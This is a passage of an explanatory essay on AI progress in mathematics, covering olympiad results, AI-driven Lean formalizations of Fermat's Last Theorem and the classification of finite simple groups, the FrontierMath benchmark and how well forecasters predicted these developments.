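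In a simple version, the model attempts one problem eight times, with some randomness, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so if two attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. It repeats this over a very large number of problems.

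Nobody has to write a worked solution or mark the individual steps. If checking a calculation or abandoning an approach that isn't working leads to more right answers, training makes the model do it more often. The method needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, because when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

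Reasoning models also improve with more computing power per answer, whether they use it to reason for longer or, as Minerva did, to make many attempts. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, had publicly available models write 32 solutions to each 2025 Olympiad problem and judge them against one another in a knockout tournament. This used between ten and a hundred times as much computation as a single attempt, and MathArena's staff said it improved the results significantly.

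This kind of training is poorly suited to proofs. As with Minerva, a right answer can hide faulty reasoning, so a model that learns only from final answers can be rewarded for an argument with gaps. When models first attempted the 2025 US national olympiad that March, none did well, because it grades proofs like the international contest does. Two months later, Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved one of that olympiad's problems of medium difficulty.

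Neither Google nor OpenAI has explained in detail how its model got from there to five complete proofs in July. OpenAI said it used only general-purpose techniques. A language model may have graded proofs during training, since such models judge competition proofs fairly well. Christiano had a different method in mind in 2021, when the serious candidate seemed to be a specialised theorem prover rather than a language model.

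### Did the 2025 medal reveal anything new?

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were a poor guide to progress because the set of problems was unlucky. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated the difficulty of the six 2025 problems at 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Since 2000, only one other contest has had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems have been rated 50, a rating Chen calls "brutal".

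AI had already solved problems harder than these five. The problem Deep Think solved in May was rated 30, and the hardest one AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. Even the public models that MathArena tested came fairly close. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the 25-rated problem in one of four tries and earned much of the credit on two others. The sixth problem was harder than any AI had solved before, so AI's failure to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

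The proofs support this reading. The third problem concerns a function f on the positive whole numbers for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a), and the task is to find how large f(n) can be compared with n. An obvious first step is to set b equal to a. Then f(a) divides aᵃ − f(a)^f(a), and because it also divides the second term, it must divide aᵃ. Trying prime numbers next leads to most of the rest of the proof. The models solved the problem this way, as people do.

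The sixth problem asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112, though the natural guess is 4,048. No language model found the answer, let alone a proof that fewer tiles would not work.

Epoch AI credits the models with becoming more reliable. Each could submit only one proof per problem, and none of the five proofs had a logical gap. Greater reliability could also matter outside mathematics, in fields where people can recognise good work but a computer can't check it.

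The critique is convincing about the difficulty of the problems, but that does not show that the result was expected. Shortly before the contest, the same writer gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, for a bronze or silver medal. He gave only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or produce a notably creative solution. Two models then solved five problems, including problem 3. Problem 3 is normally one of the two hardest, but in 2025 it was unusually easy, which partly excuses his forecast. Still, he knew that models were close to having the necessary ability, and he underestimated how soon they would produce complete proofs.

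In 2022, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would raise it by less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. That seems a fair way to treat the 2025 result.

The 2026 contest partly answers Epoch AI's objection. Several systems solved all six problems, so no unsolved hard problem could be hiding a limit on their ability. The problems also seem to have been harder for strong contestants than those in 2025, because the gold cutoff fell from 35 points to 29. The US team's results also suggest this. The team came second, but International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows that only two of its six members got full marks on the third problem and two got no points on the second.

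A perfect score does not show whether the solutions were creative. AlphaProof solved its famous algebra problem in 2024 by applying the given property repeatedly, in a long case-by-case argument that mathematicians would find tedious. Epoch AI advised judging the proofs and ignoring the medal, and that advice also applies to the 2026 papers. Open problems are a better test of originality than any competition, because their difficulty does not depend on a committee's choices in a given year.

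### Could METR's trend have predicted the medal?

After the 2025 results, some people argued that a simple extrapolation would have predicted them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a given success rate. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so after t months it should be

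H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the number of months it takes to double.

The argument starts with OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025 and had a horizon of 20 minutes at an 80% success rate. To this it adds nine months of progress, three for the time since the release and six because laboratories' internal models are ahead of their public ones. On the assumption that horizons in mathematics double every three months, that progress would raise the horizon to 160 minutes. Olympiad contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and a gold medal in 2025 required 83% of the points, so by this argument gold should have been no surprise.

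The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumptions.

| Months of progress | Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 months | 160 minutes |
| 9 | 4 months | 95 minutes |
| 9 | 7 months | 49 minutes |
| 3 | 3 months | 40 minutes |

With a doubling time of four months, a common estimate for recent models, the projection barely exceeds the 90 minutes. With seven months, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, it falls well short. The projection with a three-month doubling time also falls well short if the laboratories' assumed head start is removed.

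A critic used the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. Deep Think had scored about 50% on the US olympiad in May 2025, two months before the International Mathematical Olympiad. On METR's software tasks, going from 50% to 80% success at a given task length takes about two doublings of the time horizon. That would take six months at the fast rate, longer than the time left.

The argument has other gaps. METR's tasks were mostly in software, and the 90 minutes is the time contestants are allowed, not the time a skilled person needs. An 80% success rate also doesn't guarantee gold, because a model with an independent 80% chance on each of six problems would solve five or more only about 66% of the time.

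The published calculation also came after the result, when its author knew which assumptions would work. Without that hindsight, the method would have put the probability of a gold medal at perhaps between a third and two thirds in June 2025, and Manifold's price was already within that range, at 45%. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 could not have used the method, because METR did not publish its trend until March 2025.

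## Computer-checked proofs and how long they were expected to take

AlphaProof, which reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, learned from proofs that Lean had checked, not from final answers. AI systems have since used Lean to formalize far longer proofs, including two that mathematicians had expected to take years or had thought hopeless for people.

### Searching for a proof one step at a time

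A Lean user can build a proof from commands called tactics. After each one, Lean displays what is left to prove. Here is how that might go for the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even.

| Tactic, in words | What is left to prove |
|---|---|
| (start) | a + b is even |
| Take m with a = 2m, and n with b = 2n | a + b is even |
| Offer m + n as the number to double | a + b = 2(m + n) |
| Rewrite using known facts | nothing |

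With 100 plausible tactics at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible ten-step proofs, too many for a program to search at random. AlphaProof narrows the choice with a neural network that suggests tactics and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, continues from the most promising positions and backs out of dead ends. In the example, if it tried m instead of m + n, it would have to prove a + b = 2m, which is false unless b is zero, so it would need to go back a step.

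When the search finds a proof, DeepMind trains the network to make the successful tactics more likely. The improved network can then solve harder problems, which provide new training material. DeepMind had used much the same loop to teach its AlphaZero program chess and Go.

Few mathematical problems had been written in Lean, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements to train AlphaProof. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practice on them because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement it can try to prove or disprove. For the hardest Olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations of each problem and trained on those first, which is one reason its solutions took days.

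### Why an exact check is so useful in training

Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, and a grader wrongly accepts 1% of the bad proofs. In 1,000 attempts, the grader will accept about one good proof and ten bad ones. Training on the accepted proofs would mostly teach the model to write flawed proofs that the grader accepts. If the model were right half the time, only about 1% of the accepted proofs would be bad. A slightly unreliable grader therefore does the most harm on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn.

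Lean avoids this almost entirely, apart from bugs in its kernel, and a check usually costs far less than an expert's time. A developer can therefore have a model make thousands of attempts and keep one that passes. However, Lean accepts a valid proof of any formal statement, even a trivial one.

### Repairing whole proofs and dividing long ones

Later systems often write a complete proof, run it through Lean and use the error messages to revise it. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's record of its August 2026 project, gives a simple example. A file failed with the error "Ambiguous term". An agent (a copy of the Claude model working on its own part of the job) found that two objects in Mathlib were called Gamma, and fixed the error by using the full name of the intended one.

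This works for proofs that fit in a model's working memory. For a very long proof, a team of agents first states intermediate results, or lemmas, and proves the main theorem assuming they hold. Each lemma then becomes a new goal, which agents can split again, until every branch ends in something that Mathlib already contains or that an agent can prove directly. Many agents can work at once because each needs only the statements of the lemmas it uses.

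Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. The platform stored the overall plan, so no agent had to remember it.

Agents also checked whether a lemma was true before anyone tried to prove it, but these checks were not foolproof. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing about a case in general terms. Another calculated that case and found a counterexample before any agent had spent time on a proof.

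Checking lemmas separately could miss circular reasoning, where one lemma depends on a second that depends on the first. Anthropic therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems as a single project after the run. It then used a separate tool to confirm that the final statement was the intended one, and an independent version of the kernel to recheck the proof.

### Two benchmarks in four years

Researchers mostly used shorter problems to measure progress. miniF2F, released in 2021, has 488 formal statements from school competitions and courses, half of them reserved for testing. PutnamBench followed in 2024 with 640 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult competition for North American undergraduates.

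| Date | System | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | GPT-f (OpenAI) | 29.2% | |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search (Meta) | 41% | |
| July 2024 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | | 0.2% |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% | |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 7.4% |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | 99.6% | 50.4% |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 (ByteDance) | | 88% |

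These scores are not strictly comparable. GPT-f had eight attempts at each problem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had up to 8,192 on miniF2F. PutnamBench also grew slightly over time. But extra attempts cannot explain most of a rise from one solved problem to 88% of problems in 17 months.

Unlike the MATH scores, these scores can't come from right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Old Putnam problems are public, so systems may have seen leaked solutions, but they have also done well on new problems. Axiom Math's AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the December 2025 contest and the other four within days, according to Zhao (2026) in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*. Its 652-line proof of the first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens.

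miniF2F is saturated and PutnamBench nearly so. The developers of Lean now run a leaderboard of harder formalization problems, which they hoped would mostly be out of reach of public models at launch. One of them is Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem*.

### How long people took

Before AI, formalizing a major theorem took a team of specialists many years. Georges Gonthier and his colleagues spent six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about symmetry whose original proof filled about 255 journal pages. They finished in 2012, using the proof assistant Coq.

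The Kepler conjecture is that the usual way of stacking oranges in a shop packs them as densely as possible (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but it relied on so much computer calculation that the journal's referees could not be fully certain of it. He started formalizing the proof in 2003 and estimated that this would take about 20 years of work. He and his collaborators finished in 2014.

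Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem began in October 2024 with £1 million from a British research council and funding until September 2029. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long, but it relies on a huge amount of earlier mathematics. Buzzard's five-year goal was to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s, which he would assume for the time being, rather than to formalize everything. Even so, Science News reported in *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that* that he had come to doubt he would finish on time.

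### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Claude agents began work on 7 August 2026 and finished on the evening of 17 August. They proved about 2,100 theorems on the second day and had proved more than 10,000 in total by the sixth day.

Like Wiles, they showed that a solution to Fermat's equation would lead to a contradiction. A solution would produce an unusual object called a Frey curve, which Wiles's argument connects to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. By a theorem of Kenneth Ribet, there would then have to be a simpler modular form of a type that does not exist.

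The agents assumed only the three standard Lean axioms that Mathlib uses. However, they proved Wiles's, Ribet's and the other deep theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Their main argument works only when the exponent is a prime of at least 17, as Buzzard notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026), and earlier human work in Lean covers the smaller primes. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is therefore complete, but mathematicians can't cite it as a formal proof of the deep theorems in their general form.

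The only mathematics or Lean code that people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally suggested what to do next, for example by asking the agents to prioritize finishing Mazur's theorem, one of the deep results. The agents had human work to build on, including Mathlib, a detailed published version of Wiles's argument, and 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and another human project.

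Anthropic says the work took about six billion output tokens, or some 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof, but gives no dollar cost. Buzzard wondered whether the company had spent more than his £1 million. The 11-day figure also excludes the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final code (not counting boilerplate), and the time spent building Prove2Me.

A smaller experiment suggests that formalizing less famous theorems need not be expensive. Anthropic's researchers used agents on three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days.

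The Fermat code is about 13 million lines long, over five times the length of Mathlib, but about a fifth of the lines in its proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project, so its length overstates how much mathematics it contains. The code is also hard to maintain. An update to Lean and Mathlib required changes to 26% of the proof files. When Buzzard first tried to compile the code, his own computer ran out of memory. He then compiled it on a 96-core machine lent by Anthropic, and Lean accepted the proof.

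Buzzard's project therefore still has a purpose. He is writing general definitions that other people can reuse in Mathlib, and a guide to the modern proof for human readers. His five years and Anthropic's 11 days were for different products, so comparing them exaggerates the gain in speed. But the Anthropic team did what most people thought was the hard part, and went further than Buzzard had promised to.

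### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

On 26 October 2026, Axiom Math released a much longer formal proof, of the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. A group here is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers.

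The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The Feit–Thompson theorem is only one part of it. At the pace Gonthier's team formalized that theorem, formalizing the whole proof would have taken about 350 years.

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work started from a plan with 108 milestones. Axiom's account gives people a larger role than Anthropic's does, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists eight people as mathematical contributors.

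Unlike the Fermat project, this one found errors in the published proof. Most were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true, although its published proof was wrong.

A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), traces the error to a 1986 proof by John Walter. One of the proof's key claims fails for the group PSL₂(49). The repair needed a new theorem, which Axiom's system proved in collaboration with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, using ideas that Solomon published in 1976.

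Specialists had missed larger problems before. They announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but filling one gap took until 2004 and required 1,221 more pages. The proof was so long that nobody had read all of it, so a computer check was worth having.

The formal statement may still not be exactly right. It depends on around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and in November Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considered the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is correct. The proof rules out a definition that leaves a real simple group off the list, because the theorem would then be false. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would only make the theorem easier to prove, so a person still needs to read the definitions.

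### The few forecasts with dates

Few people published dated forecasts of when Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups would be formally proven. The best source is a small play-money market on Manifold, *Which theorems will be formally proven in Lean* (renamed *Which theorems will be officially formally proven in Lean* by April 2026), which covers proofs by the end of 2028. Traders gave Fermat's Last Theorem a 34% chance in May 2025, 78% in October 2025 and 63% in April 2026. They gave the classification a 24% chance in April 2026.

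Both proofs arrived more than two years before the deadline, but the traders had not given dates within that period. One way to estimate what they implied about 2026 is to assume that the chance of a proof in any month, if there is none yet, stays constant. For Fermat, with 3.9 months from the April price to the proof and 32.4 to the deadline, this gives

1 − (1 − 0.63)^(3.9/32.4) ≈ 11%

The same calculation gives about 5% for the classification by late October. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have put more probability on later years, so the true figures could be lower.

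That is some evidence that the forecasts were too cautious, but it comes from only 22 traders, and the two results are not independent or randomly chosen from the market's list. Traders may also have worried about the market's rule that the Lean community must accept a proof.

Another apparent forecast has a similar problem. In May 2026, the Manifold market *Will Fermat's last theorem proof be completely formalized in Lean in 2026?* stood at 9%, but the proof had to be part of Mathlib to count. Buzzard had explained in the comments that a finished proof would almost certainly exist outside Mathlib first.

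Forecasts over longer periods look better. In December 2024, the community forecast on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* was 85% that AI would be able to formalize arbitrary published proofs before 2030. Two famous successes do not show that AI can formalize arbitrary proofs, but the 127 forecasters expected this kind of ability within a few years.

Buzzard made one good prediction and one poor one. In November 2024, Wu (2024) started a discussion among Lean users, *The state of finite simple groups*, and suggested that formalizing even a shorter, 5,000-page version of the classification might be too ambitious. Buzzard replied that it was hopeless for people, but that he would not be surprised if AI could do a decent job soon. He thought the classification suited AI better than Fermat's Last Theorem did, because its arguments need less background machinery. AI formalized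 both within two years, but finished Fermat's Last Theorem first.

By April 2026 he sounded more cautious about his own project. He told Science News that he had not yet seen any AI advance that would help with it, but that a tool able to handle Fermat's Last Theorem quickly might exist in five years. One arrived about four months later. His statement can't be scored as a forecast, because he gave no probability or most likely date. Still, he was the leading expert on the problem, and he plainly did not expect a solution that summer.

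Even the agents doing the work overestimated how long it would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. They had estimated months for Ribet's theorem and proved the case they needed on day 11. Another step, estimated at weeks, took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. The models may have learned these estimates from people who write Lean by hand. Anthropic published these examples as highlights of the run, so they may not be typical.

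At least one cautious prediction may still turn out to be right. In March, a mathematician interviewed by The World (2026) did not expect automatic formalization to be practical in all areas of mathematics within the next couple of years.

### From checking proofs to finding them

Buzzard considers the Fermat result mathematically uninformative. He was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, and the agents followed the published argument without adding to it. He did learn that AI can formalize thousands of pages of difficult literature.

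Formalizing a known proof is more like finding a new one when an agent works on a single lemma and has to fill gaps in the published argument. On day 5 of the Fermat run, an agent got stuck on a geometric argument and replaced it with an algebraic one based on a theorem of John Milnor. Choosing that theorem took some skill, but the theorem was already known, and so was the statement the agent had to prove.

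The Unbalanced Group Theorem is better evidence, because the published argument failed and the repair required a new theorem. Even so, the group theorists already believed the result, had a 1976 theory to build on, and helped with the work, which is more support than open conjectures usually have.

The order of events also suggests that formalization is a poor guide to when AI will make discoveries. AI models did well on the First Proof research questions six months before the Fermat proof. A forecaster who expected AI to master the existing literature before producing new results would have predicted those results too late.

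Formalization now helps more directly with new research. Anthropic reports that Claude uses partial Lean proofs to test its ideas while working on new problems. Some mathematicians have started to publish a Lean proof first to establish priority and write the readable version later, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. A formal check can also catch mistakes that would otherwise be published. Of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October, three have since been withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

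## FrontierMath, where one forecast was accurate and another late

Two groups of forecasters predicted the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. One group's median was almost exactly right. The other group, which answered about six months later, expected slower progress.

### Problems that end in a number

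More than 70 mathematicians helped create the benchmark, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models. They wrote new problems, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private so that a model could not look up the answers. Epoch AI rates about a quarter of the problems as undergraduate level (Tier 1), half as graduate level (Tier 2) and a quarter as research level (Tier 3). A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

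In May 2025, Epoch AI brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4. Yang-Hui He, who was one of the mathematicians, describes the work in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The aim was to find problems that a professional mathematician might work on or give to a very gifted student.

Ken Ono wrote one of the two public examples. The solver must first find the smallest prime number that meets four conditions from number theory. That prime and a second one linked to it determine a point, and the solver has to find the limit near that point of an expression built from an infinite sum and an infinite product. The limit is a root of a certain polynomial. Putting the two primes into that polynomial and doing a little more arithmetic gives a whole number with about 70 digits. A mistake at any stage would almost certainly give the wrong number, and nobody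 could guess the right one.

This format makes answers easy to mark. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes Epoch AI's standard test, in which a model can reason and run Python code within a limit of a million tokens. The model then submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

As with MATH, a right answer doesn't show that the model has a proof. Epoch AI's staff say that models can sometimes reach the answer through an informal argument. A model can also find a shortcut. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 preprint unknown to the problem's author. The rules allow models to search the literature, but the problem was easier than its author had intended.

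Mathematicians expected the benchmark to last. Yang-Hui He recalls a feeling at the launch that the benchmark would be safe for years and that models would not get past 5%. Epoch AI wrote that some Tier 4 problems might resist AI "for decades", as quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on an AI system for mathematical research. Neither statement included a probability, so they show the mood of the time but can't be scored.

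### OpenAI's funding and access

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a contractor complained that most contributors had thought the questions and answers would stay fully private.

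Epoch AI replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except 50 solutions that Epoch AI was holding back for independent tests. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to name it, but could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, and accepted that it should have been more open with them. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

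A verbal promise is weak protection, and a company can gain from seeing a test without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model. Epoch AI later checked whether GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of those problems and 42% of the held-back ones. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of those OpenAI had solutions to and 55% of the held-back ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only 53 problems were held back on Tiers 1–3 and 20 on Tier 4, so a modest advantage could easily go undetected.

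Other companies' results are better evidence because only OpenAI had early access to the problems. That access may have raised some of OpenAI's scores, but it can't explain why the whole field improved. Google's Gemini 2.5 held the record in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held it in June 2026.

### From 2% to 94%

These are the best scores on Tiers 1–3 at various dates.

| Date | Model | Score | Test |
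|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best available | 2% | Epoch AI, unfinished problem set |
| December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI) | about 24% | OpenAI's own |
| April 2025 | o4-mini (OpenAI) | 19% | Epoch AI, version 1 |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 29% | Epoch AI, version 1 |
| December 2025 | Best available | 40.7% | Epoch AI, version 1 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 50% | Epoch AI, version 1 |
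| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 87% | Epoch AI, version 2 |
| September 2026 | Best available | 94% | Probably version 2 |

Scores appear to fall in early 2025 because the tester changed. When Epoch AI ran o3 itself, the model's best score was 18.7%. Epoch AI's own records also depend on which runs one counts, since *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 led Epoch AI's September 2025 standings with 24.83%, which is below Gemini's 29%.

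The benchmark changed more on 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI released a corrected version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. In Tiers 1–3, its staff corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed another five. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that models ranked in much the same order on the new version but all scored higher.

Some of the rise from 50% to 87% therefore came from repairs to the test. If every error had made the marking program reject a right answer, a perfect solver would have scored only 172/300, or about 57%, on the old version. The real ceiling was probably higher. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that by October 2025 models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once, and they had probably not yet solved every sound problem. But the old scores clearly understated what models could do.

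The 94% comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). It is over 50 points above the score at the end of 2025, and nobody has published how much of that gain is due to the corrections.

Progress on Tier 4 was even faster. Models released in April 2025 scored close to zero. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems (13%) that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026. In May, the system described in *AI co-mathematician* solved 23 of the 48 (48%). Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves, out of the developers' sight. But the system used its own tools and had no limit on tokens, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

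Claude Fable 5 then scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% in September. Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, so the rise from 48% to 88% reflects both better models and a better test. Still, a score of 98% on about 40 problems leaves roughly one unsolved, little more than a year after mathematicians wrote the problems.

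Yang-Hui He goes too far when he concludes that AI can now solve 90% of well-defined research problems in any branch of mathematics. The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems already knew the answers, and they chose questions that end in a single number, which most research does not.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked its readers and followers to predict where AI would be at the end of the year. Of the 421 people who answered, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, like human extinction.

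The forecasters' median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Of the 132 people who gave a usable 80% range for this question, 76.5% gave one that contained the result.

Epoch AI also analysed the rest of the survey. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 matches a human expert. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software, Cybench uses problems from professional cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld covers simple tasks on a computer.

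| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
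| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that once scores on a benchmark start rising, they quickly reach its limit, and that companies were training hard for this one. Both points were reasonable, and Epoch AI was slightly puzzled that scores stopped near 81%.

Forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low. Many forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of AI cyberattacks. Others did not extrapolate the existing trend and said only that the benchmark looked hard.

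The revenue forecast was the worst miss, only partly because its starting figure was out of date. Annualised revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected it to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew about 4.8 times. So people who expected machines to outdo human workers within a few years were still too cautious about AI companies' revenue over the next twelve months.

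Their forecasts about risk were also somewhat cautious. OpenAI grades its models for dangerous abilities, and the median respondent gave a 60% chance that the grade for cybersecurity would rise during 2025, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three grades rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended. But respondents expected public concern to grow far more than it did.

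### LEAP and its slower forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the XPT, started LEAP in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts from the kinds of experts that policymakers consult. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on the first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had been especially engaged in earlier studies.

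Experts received about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. For questions with numerical answers, respondents usually gave a median and 25th and 75th percentiles.

Experts who chose to take part could differ from those who did not. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups to correct for this. They also weighted the four professions equally and adjusted the public sample to match the US population. These adjustments made little difference to the overall results.

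The FrontierMath question covered only Tiers 1–3. Participants saw a chart of past scores and learned that the best score Epoch AI had measured by then was 19%.

| Group | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, median | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| LEAP public, median | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| AI Digest respondents, median | 40% | not asked | not asked |
| Result | 40.7% | | |

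Superforecasters gave much the same answers as the experts. The experts disagreed with one another. For 2030, a quarter of them gave a median forecast of 60% or lower, and a quarter gave 90% or higher.

Murphy and colleagues also report that 23% of experts expected FrontierMath to be saturated by 2030, meaning that they gave a median forecast of at least 90%. Coincidentally, 23% was also the average probability the experts gave to a "rapid progress" world in 2030, in which AI rivals or surpasses the best people in most fields, but that figure is a probability about AI in general rather than a share of experts.

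The experts' error for the end of 2025 was modest. The result was just below the typical expert's 75th percentile of 41.3%, so it was just inside the range they thought most likely, but it was above the public's 75th percentile of 35%.

Forecasts for later dates were much less accurate. By September 2026, the reported score was 94%, far above the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030. It was also above 70%, the typical expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2027. But that is not quite the score LEAP asked experts to forecast. If Epoch AI changed the problems, LEAP's rules called for testing new models on the original version, where a score of 94% may have been impossible.

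A fairer comparison uses only the old version, on which GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in early 2026. A straight line between the experts' median forecasts for 2025 and 2027 reaches that score in about July 2027, more than a year later. The public expected it at the end of 2030. Both forecasts were therefore too late even before the corrections raised scores.

### Why one forecast was closer

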